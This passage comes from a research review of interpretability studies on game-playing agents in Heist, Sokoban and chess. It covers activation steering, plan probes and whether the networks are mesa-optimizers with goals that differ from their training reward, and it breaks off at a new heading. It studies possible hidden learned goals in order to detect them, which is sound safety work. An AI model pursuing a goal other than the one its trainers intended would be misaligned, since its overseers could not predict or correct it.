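A master's thesis extended the approach to Heist, a game in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opening locks on the way to a gem. The student used a network with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen and trained it on an unlimited supply of levels. Even in a maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

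The student found no equivalent of the cheese channels. In a simple maze with one object at the end, the same channels responded to every key and to the gem. Their activations rose and fell in nearly the same pattern over an episode whichever object was there (the average correlation was 0.93 or higher in two layers), but the overall level differed. The student also trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features in the hope that each feature will be understandable. These didn't produce a separate feature for each object either.

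Adding one constant to every activation in a late convolutional layer changed the agent's target. With a constant of +4.8, the agent went for the green key first 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. Steering vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well. The student proposes that strongly negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects each object. Raising all the activations would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This explains the switch to the green key but not to the red one, and the student could not predict which constant would select which object.

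To test this explanation, the student set the activations to zero in some arms of a four-armed maze. The agent then always went to an unedited arm. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. This is the most reliable retargeting in any of these studies, and zero is within the network's normal range, unlike the values used in most of the student's other edits to individual channels. Yet the edit evidently acts on places rather than objects, so someone could use it to steer the agent perfectly without knowing what the agent was seeking.

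The cheese agent developed dedicated channels for its one target, while the Heist agent shared channels among several targets. This difference could come from the number of targets, the Heist agent's smaller network or its different training. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had learned from the cheese study to look for one set of channels per goal would have looked for the wrong thing in Heist.

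### What would count as finding a goal?

Retargeting alone isn't enough to demonstrate a learned goal, because it can work by changing where the agent detects an object, which places it treats as worth visiting, or how far through the game it appears to be. A convincing demonstration would change which things the agent pursues without changing its detection of them or its skill at reaching them. The constant added in Heist comes closest, because it switched the agent from one key to another and the agent could still find its way. But if the constant worked by imitating a later stage of the game, the agent was still following its usual order, starting from the wrong stage.

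It would also help to know what an agent's goals are before looking for them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to measure this from behaviour. The researchers trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then let every agent choose between pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, most of which it had never met in training. They gave each object $X$ a score $u_X$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

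$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. The training did not require this consistency. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. These results are relevant to the cheese agent because the student who studied its direction channels had guessed that it first learned to go to the corner and never completely lost the habit.

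Consistent choices don't prove that a network contains a goal, because a network that added up a fixed attraction for each shape and color would also choose consistently. But the scores give interpretability researchers something definite to look for. If something inside the network corresponds to the score for red crosses, increasing it should make the agent choose red crosses more often over every alternative, wherever the objects are, without making it detect crosses that aren't there. The researchers didn't look for this inside their networks. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since the mazes are small and each training stage lasts only 3 million steps.

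## What did Sokoban agents show about learned planning?

The experiments on the cheese agent didn't show whether it worked out a route or followed a set of local habits. An agent in a maze also has little need to think ahead, because it can walk back after a wrong turn.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so some mistakes can't be undone. If a box ends up in a corner that isn't a target, the level is lost. A push can also block a route that another box will need twenty moves later. Solving Sokoban levels in general belongs to a class of problems (PSPACE-complete) for which nobody knows an efficient method. Researchers often use the game to test planning algorithms.

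### An agent that does better with time to think

Researchers had usually made agents plan by giving them a model of the game, or by shaping the network like a known planning algorithm. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, did neither. They trained a model-free agent on 900,000 generated levels, each with four boxes. Its network was recurrent, which means that activations from one moment feed into the computation at the next. It had three convolutional layers with memory and ran through all of them three times before each move. If $s_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous move, $i_t$ is the encoded image of the board, and $f$ is one pass through the layers, then

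$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

Each pass is called a tick. The memory has the same layout as the board, and each layer sends detailed information only to neighbouring squares, so relating a box to a distant target takes several ticks.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84%.

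Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planning agent should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to compute. To test the last point, they made the agent do nothing for up to ten moves at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times. The board didn't change during the wait, so the extra computation must have helped. A recurrent network whose memory did not follow the layout of the board showed no such gain.

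The result doesn't show whether the network used the extra computation to compare plans or to recognize more complicated patterns in the position, as a deeper network could. It would be a candidate for a mesa-optimizer only if it was comparing plans.

### A maze network that fills dead ends

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wanted to study real examples of mesa-optimizers, so he looked for neural networks that plan. In February 2023 he tried a recurrent network that solved mazes. He trained it with correct answers, not rewards, to color in the path between two points in 9 by 9 mazes. He then ran it on a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 rounds of computation.

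From these pictures, he inferred that the network marked the dead ends and extended the marks back along the corridors. At each junction, the marking stopped until all the branches but one were filled, then continued along the last branch. The squares that remained unmarked formed the path. This known method, called dead-end filling, works because the mazes have no loops.

Garriga-Alonso considered the network technically a learned optimizer, since it could connect any two points. But it could pursue only a very limited range of goals, so he thought it would not teach researchers much about more capable mesa-optimizers. It also never had to choose between routes, because there was always just one. In Sokoban, an agent has to decide which box goes to which target, by what route and in what order.

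### Reading the next fifty moves

Garriga-Alonso and his colleagues at FAR.AI then trained their own copy of the Sokoban network and released it for others to study. It has 1.29 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose weak edits to the agent's direction were mentioned earlier, found in the same study that a different probe worked much better.

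For each square, this probe reads the network's memory at that position and predicts which way the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. When drawn on the board, the predictions form trails of arrows from boxes to targets. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 86.4 out of 100. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 moves in advance, excluding the first five moves of each level, when the plan was still forming.

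They then tested whether the network used this information. Let $h$ be the activations at a square and $p$ the probe's weights for some direction. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

They made edits like this for several probes and counted how often the agent acted accordingly.

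| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on it rarely worked. Only edits to the box directions strongly affected behaviour.

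Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent tended not to follow an edit that would push a box against a wall that the box later had to leave. For the best-case column, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. The rise to 82.5% could come entirely from having three attempts, so it isn't evidence that bad directions explain the failures.

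The edits also didn't last. When the researchers stopped making them, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The researchers suggested this happened because they had changed the plan at one square while the network's memory of the other squares still contradicted the change.

### Why the agent paces

The team repeated the waiting experiment and found that six "thinking steps" raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps the benefit shrank slightly. The probe showed that the trails of arrows grew longer during the thinking steps and predicted the agent's later moves more accurately. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time, often blocking the rest of the solution.

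On its own, the agent sometimes walked in a small loop at the start of a level without touching a box. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, compared this to people pacing while they think. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move and earns 10 for finishing a level. Four extra moves lose it 0.4 points, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points (ignoring discounting and the points for individual boxes).

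Several experiments support this explanation. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the loops in the first five moves. When the researchers waited until the agent was about to walk a loop and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead, 82% of the loops disappeared. The box probe was also less accurate when loops began than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51 against 68), and it improved faster during loops than at other times.

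The team also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total delay stayed about the same. If most loops were navigation errors, the agents would have no reason to replace them with standing still. Some loops probably are errors, since a quarter of the early ones remained even when the agent had time to think.

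The researchers had good evidence of what the pacing was for, much of it from changing the game and watching the agent. They could also read a plan from the network's memory, but they still did not know how the network produced it. *Pacing Outside the Box* called the details of that process mysterious.

### Three tests for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), a second group that included Garriga-Alonso, trained and studied their own network of the same design. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they said that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them, even without an explicit model of the game. They then looked for evidence of planning in three steps.

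First, they used probes to look for information about future moves. One probe predicted the direction of each box, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter a square. Each had only 160 weights and read the network's memory at a single square. Both did far better than probes that read the board, so the network, not the probes, had computed the information.

The researchers then watched plans form. Trails of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several growing at once. In some levels the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. In others, a box's trail switched to a different target. The researchers chose these examples by hand, but they also tested the probes on 1,000 levels while the agent stood still for five moves, and found that accuracy improved as the network ran its 15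 ticks.

Finally, the researchers intervened on the network in levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's memory. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent chose its own route and 200 in which it chose a route for a box. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

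| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, and their success rates varied widely between draws, so disturbing the short route was sometimes enough to divert the agent. The results for boxes in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random edits almost never worked there.

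Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's walk in over 90% of levels, whereas edits to the agent's direction had worked only 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues. But Bush and colleagues edited a whole route throughout the episode, on simple levels of their own design, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time on some of the hardest levels available. Taufeeque and colleagues' method is a better guide to how reliably someone could control the agent in normal play.

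Bush and colleagues also followed the network through the first 50 million steps of its training. As the probes became more accurate, the number of additional levels the agent solved when given thinking time also rose. One would expect this if the network used its thinking time to improve the plan that the probes detected.

### How the network builds a plan

All these studies relied on probes, which show what a network represents but not how it computes those representations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of FAR.AI's network directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The network's three layers have 96 memory channels in total, each a grid that matches the board once the researchers correct for small shifts. They inspected every channel and could interpret many of them without a probe. In a channel for pushing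 boxes down, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. The researchers called such channels path channels.

In a simplified example, a box is in the top left corner of an open three-by-three area, the target is in the bottom right corner, and the player has room to walk around the outside. The player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes take four pushes.

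When the network receives the image of the board, its first weights activate the path channels next to important objects. "Down" and "right" both become active at the box. "Down" becomes active on the square above the target and "right" on the square to its left, because a push from either square would put a box on the target.

The plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. (A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position.) A downward push moves a box one square down, so one kernel copies "down" from each square to the square below it. Another copies it to the square above, which extends a plan backward from the target. Weaker kernels add turns. The fragments from the box and the target soon meet:

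| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | box: down and right | right | down |
| **Row 2** | down | | down |
| **Row 3** | right | right | target |

Both routes are now complete, but the agent can push the box in only one direction. The short-term path channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so whichever is stronger grows and the other fades. Leaving out turns and most details of the network, the update for the "down" channel $D$ at row $r$ and column $c$ looks roughly like

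$$D'(r,c) \approx D(r,c) + a\,D(r-1,c) + a\,D(r+1,c) - b\,R(r,c),$$

where $R$ is the "right" channel and $a$ and $b$ are positive. The two terms with $a$ extend the plan, and the term with $b$ is the competition. In the paper's own example of two equally good routes, "down" won because its channel reinforced itself slightly more strongly. When the researchers deleted the inhibiting weights in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

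The same kernels also remove bad plans. Suppose the bottom left square is a wall. The chain of "down" pushes from the box runs into it, and the network puts a negative value there. The term $a\,D(r+1,c)$ carries that negative value up to the square above the wall and then towards the box. This weakens "down" at the box until "right" is stronger, so the agent takes the route along the top.

The researchers tested this on a larger board, where a trail from the target ran into a wall, faded back to an earlier turning point, and took another route. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the trail didn't fade and the final plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for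 short-term ones.

The network needs both kinds of channel because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channels store the first push, and the long-term channels store the second until the first is over.

The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, plans faded before they could connect a distant box and target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. Larger increases could make the plans chaotic.

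### How much remains unexplained?

The paper's title describes a mechanism, but its abstract claims only to "partially reverse-engineer" the network. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They classed 59 as path channels and checked this division by erasing each group's memory of the previous tick. Erasing the path channels' memory reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 still reduced it by 10.5%.

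Even a correct label describes a channel imperfectly. The researchers tried to reproduce each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. Their reproduction had a correlation with the real activity of 0.66 for the box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine several directions. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple formula could not represent plans that the agent later abandoned.

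The explanation of the agent's behaviour has larger gaps. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second, and returns to the first to save walking. The researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it selects. Sokoban levels are often hard because of the order of pushes, so the paper explains how the agent chooses a route for one box much better than how it solves a whole level.

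However, the main findings held up when the team trained four more networks with different random seeds. These also had path channels, extension kernels and signs of the same competition, although the signs of competition were less clear in some. The team says that, as far as they know, no one has described a network this complex in as much detail. But it took a number of researchers several years to get this far with a network of 1.29 million weights.

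### Does the network search?

The studies use similar evidence to reach different conclusions about search. Bush and colleagues thought the agent's planning strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search, which looks for a route from the start and from the goal at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not explicitly generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. Later slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the network as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and suggest it as a test case for automating interpretability research.

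The 2024 conclusion relied mainly on failed attempts to find search in the network. A probe for the value of each plan didn't work, and levels that needed more thinking steps did not take more effort for A*, a standard search algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues noted that the network might search in some other way. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but had not found two plans represented at once or a mechanism for choosing between them.

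*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* showed that two routes can be active at the same time, that obstacles weaken the ones that can't work, and that competition between routes selects one. This overturns much of the case against search, which was partly made before this evidence existed. It also supports what Bush and colleagues had inferred from watching the arrows.

However, search alone does not meet the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, which also requires an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The FAR.AI researchers make a weaker claim about such an objective, saying in their slides only that they found "sort of a value function". They argue that a path channel's activation resembles an estimate of how good a move is, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the competition favours the higher value.

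One experiment shows that the resemblance is loose. The researchers used a level with a 13-push route and a 7-push route. Before the agent started, they wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing before the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The activations therefore did not measure a route's length. In normal play, the network tends to choose short routes because their parts connect sooner, not because it scores them higher.

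It could still be a search for any workable route, with the activations recording which routes reach the target. But then the objective is hard to separate from the procedure, because the network selects a plan when the kernels extend it successfully, and it may have no separate score for finished plans. Dead-end filling raised the same difficulty in a simpler form.

Hubinger and colleagues also described one possible learned optimizer, a network that learns to use tree search to explore the consequences of different moves. The Sokoban network learned something more limited. Its weights encode where a push will move a box and which pushes are impossible, but nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions for all four boxes.

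The network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer if the definition is read broadly, since it considers alternative routes, rejects some based on their predicted consequences, and follows one of the rest. This is much more than anyone has shown for the maze or CoinRun agents. Under a strict reading, the case is incomplete because researchers have not identified an explicit objective that the search uses. The paper's claim to settle whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist is too strong.

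### Did anyone find a different goal?

According to the slides, the FAR.AI team aims to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. The Sokoban studies made real progress on the first question but much less on the second.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to have found a difference between the training reward, which penalized every move, and the values in the network's path channels, which ignore a plan's length. The researchers describe this difference as benign. It appeared when they wrote half-finished plans into the network's memory, but in ordinary play the network usually finds short routes. It's doubtful that this is a difference in goals, since a planner that takes the first good route it finds may still have the goal of finishing quickly.

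Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal that best accounts for what a system does. The agent's behaviour fits the goal of getting boxes onto targets in few moves. The experiment with the two routes suggests that the internal process doesn't directly use the "few moves" part of that goal, but it gives no evidence that the agent would pursue something other than targets.

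The early pushes that blocked levels fit an unfinished plan better than a wrong goal. With time to think, the agent placed its first box later and solved the level, though its weights and rewards hadn't changed. An observer who saw only the moves could easily have concluded instead that the agent had learned to collect the point for each box as soon as possible.

The researchers also tested the networks on unfamiliar levels, including larger boards and boards with extra boxes. These tests showed how far the agent's skill extended. Unlike moving the coin in CoinRun, they did not distinguish the goal of pushing boxes onto targets from another goal that would have earned the same reward in training.

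None of these studies tried a Sokoban version of that experiment, though it would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could train the network only on levels in which every target is next to a wall, then give it levels with targets in the open. It might have learned to push boxes to targets, or just to squares beside walls. Because its plans are readable, researchers could use the ends of the trails of arrows to predict where the agent will push the boxes before it moves any, then check the prediction against what it does.

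## What did chess networks add?

The Sokoban networks have just over a million weights, and researchers had to work out for themselves how a good player of that game thinks. Chess networks are much larger. The one researchers have examined most closely is a transformer with 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Programs built on such networks play better than any human. But chess has exact rules and centuries of theory, so researchers can change a position and rerun the network, use a chess engine to check whether a move wins, and ask strong players whether an explanation makes sense.

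### Search outside the network, look-ahead inside it

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes its two parts, a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and produces a policy and a value, which here estimates the result of the game. The search is a hand-written program that simulates moves from the current position, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and then starts again from the current position to explore further. It spends most of its visits on moves that the policy favours or that have led to good positions so far. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move.

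Leela Chess Zero works in much the same way. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's policy learns to copy the results of the search. If the search visits move $m$ a total of $N(m)$ times and the network gives that move probability $p(m)$, training tries to minimize

$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_k N(k)}\,\log p(m).$$

This is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares of visits. The value output learns to predict the final result.

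When the network chooses a move without the search, it receives only the current position and runs through its layers once, so any look-ahead must happen in the activations of that single pass. Playing strength also depends on the search, and AlphaZero is superhuman only with it. A bot that used one of Leela's policy networks alone reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, clearly below the best human players. Newer networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela won tournaments that included Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, but those results were for the full program, including the search.

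Leela's training also makes it an imperfect example of what reinforcement learning produces. The Sokoban agents learned from reward and had no search to imitate, but the Leela network that most of these studies examined learned from records of searches by an earlier network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same kind of supervised training for a later Leela network. If such a network looks ahead, that may be because it learned to predict the output of a program that does.

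### Which human concepts does AlphaZero's network contain?

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, and McGrath and colleagues tested whether its network still came to represent concepts that human players use. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including material (the pieces each side has), king safety and mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and pawn patterns. For each concept, they trained linear probes on positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in the network's million-step training run.

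The board already contains all the information that a probe could find, so the researchers tested whether the network made that information easier for a linear model to read. As a control, they trained the same probes on the raw board. The probes trained on the network's activations predicted many concepts more accurately, which means that the network had partly computed them. As a second control, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method couldn't fit just any label.

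Many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in a very similar way. When the researchers tried to predict the value function from sets of concepts, material was the main predictor early on, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Some simple-looking concepts also came late. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), McGrath and colleagues' plots show the "bishop pair" (having both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop) most clearly near the end of training, in the middle to late layers.

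McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The network may also compute something that only tends to agree with Stockfish's formula. The probes' predictions were also incomplete. Because people had defined every concept in advance, the probes could not reveal an idea that no player had named. In a preliminary attempt to avoid predefined concepts, the researchers applied non-negative matrix factorization, which the CoinRun group had also used, to the network's activations. Some of the resulting factors were related to the choice of move.

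### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for ideas that human players did not already have. (A journal version followed in 2025.) For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of a preferred and a rejected line. The researchers looked for the sparsest direction $v$ that satisfied

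$$v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for every } t.$$

Such a direction represents something that increases along the preferred line. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids. Nobody has to say beforehand what the direction means.

The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero's network on positions that exemplified each direction, then tested whether it found AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They discarded the 97.6% of directions that failed this test. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than activations from human games.

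Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles before trying new puzzles built from the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Puzzles seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

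In one of the concepts, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop. The advanced pawn left a weakness that later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's idea in none of the first four puzzles and in two of the last four.

All four players improved, but only by about five, three, two and one puzzles, out of the 12 or 16 that each attempted per stage. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and Schut and colleagues say the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Solving a puzzle also meant choosing AlphaZero's move. Still, the study addressed a weakness of ordinary probes, because the researchers found the directions first and experts judged them afterwards. The grandmasters described some of the ideas as new or unnatural. However, they learned them from lines the search had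 calculated, and the directions were used only to select which positions to show.

### One puzzle inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for information about future moves in Leela's policy network, which they ran without search. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model has for each token. It scores a move using only the final activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers thought the network might also store information about a future move in the activations for that move's squares.

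In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn can take it. (Chess squares are named by a letter for the column and a number for the row.) Taking the knight is Black's only possible reply, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate, which wins the game. The knight's move is good only because of the rook's later move to h4. To someone counting pieces, it looks like a blunder, since White loses a knight and gets nothing back.

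To see whether the network used that fact, the researchers made a small change to the position on the square h6, after which Leela no longer favoured the knight move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed version, a technique called activation patching. The more this lowers the probability of the knight move, the more that square matters.

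In an early layer, h6 mattered most, as expected, since the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land on White's next turn. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight would land immediately.

The same pattern appeared across the set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, overwriting the landing square of the player's next move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the changed square, averaged only 0.55.

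They then looked for the parts of the network that move this information. One of its 360 attention heads, called L12H12, stood out. For every position, a head computes a 64 by 64 table of numbers that control how much information passes from each square to each other square. In the example, the relevant number controls what passes from h4, the square of the future move, to g6, the square of the present one. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

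Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network uses the rook heads to work out what a rook could do from h4, blocking the information that leaves h4 through these heads should make it less likely to choose the knight move. They tested this on puzzles with longer solutions, each time blocking the heads for the piece that would make the next move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect.

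Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the player's next move would land, given the landing square of the first move. The probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles it had not seen, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. This result alone would have the same weakness as the AlphaZero probes, but the interventions show that the network also uses this kind of information to choose its move.

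### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move, and kept 22,500. They discarded a puzzle if a network with only 390,000 weights gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, since shallow pattern-matching might solve it, or if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, so that the probe had one clear line to predict.

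These are sensible ways to find look-ahead if it exists, but they limit the conclusion to difficult, nearly forced tactics that Leela gets right. The study can't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, and the 92% doesn't apply to positions with several reasonable continuations. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% before the filtering. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the table. Jenner and colleagues claim only an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, which their evidence supports.

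Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the player's next move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on one square, two different heads mattered more. When the opponent replied on another square, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found information about the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both sides' moves, though the seventh was much harder for a probe to read. He thinks the network treats the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly. The differences between kinds of puzzle suggest that the network has several mechanisms for looking ahead in particular tactical patterns, and perhaps no general procedure.

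### Does the network compare different lines?

Search requires comparing several lines of play rather than looking ahead along just one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela makes such comparisons. Cruz used 609 puzzles with alternative lines and reports that disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had information about both.

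Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network, BT4. They trained sparse approximations of its attention and feed-forward layers, which split the computation into features that were easier to inspect. They then zeroed features one at a time to see which ones affected the probability of each move. For the network's two most probable moves, the 100 most influential features overlapped by only 7% on average. This was more than the 0.17% expected by chance, but most of the features that supported one move did not support the other. The researchers call this parallel reasoning. They also say that in one position they recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, along with more of the computation around it.

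Separate support for two moves isn't enough for search, which also requires evaluating the plans and choosing between them. Leela's policy output scores each move from the move's start and end squares, then compares the scores. With this kind of output, a network that recognized patterns and never looked ahead could also have mostly separate features for each move, and Lin and colleagues note that their result fits the output's design. There is good evidence that Leela predicts the consequences of the best move, but less that it does this for the moves it rejects. The tree search around the network clearly compares lines of play, but people programmed it, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer that emerged from training.

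### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not show whether look-ahead decides the move when something else in the network favours a different one. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in the same network with the logit lens, a method that removes what the later layers add and converts an earlier layer's activations directly into move probabilities. In many puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles, and after applying filters like those in the earlier study, they had 8,648 of them and 23,601 solved ones.

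The look-ahead mechanism still appeared to work in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the landing square of the player's next move had an unusually large effect, the same entry in L12H12 mattered, and a probe could predict that square with up to 79% accuracy (90% for solved puzzles). About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the correct move with one that was neither a capture nor a check.

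The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured safe play. They calculated a direction in the activations that made the network prefer moves reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in layer 13 the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 that it had previously solved.

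The result supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. Puzzles often reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive should help with many kinds of failure. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't described how the network implements its preference for safety.

Lin and colleagues found a similar case in BT4. White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Zeroing the feature that detected that pawn had nearly the same effect. The researchers concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. They chose the position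 as a case study, so it can't show how common the problem is.

The external search can correct such errors. Given enough simulations, the full Leela program solved the forgotten puzzles, though it needed more search than it would have needed with the policy from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles the network already solved, the final layer helped the search.

### What do these studies reveal about goals?

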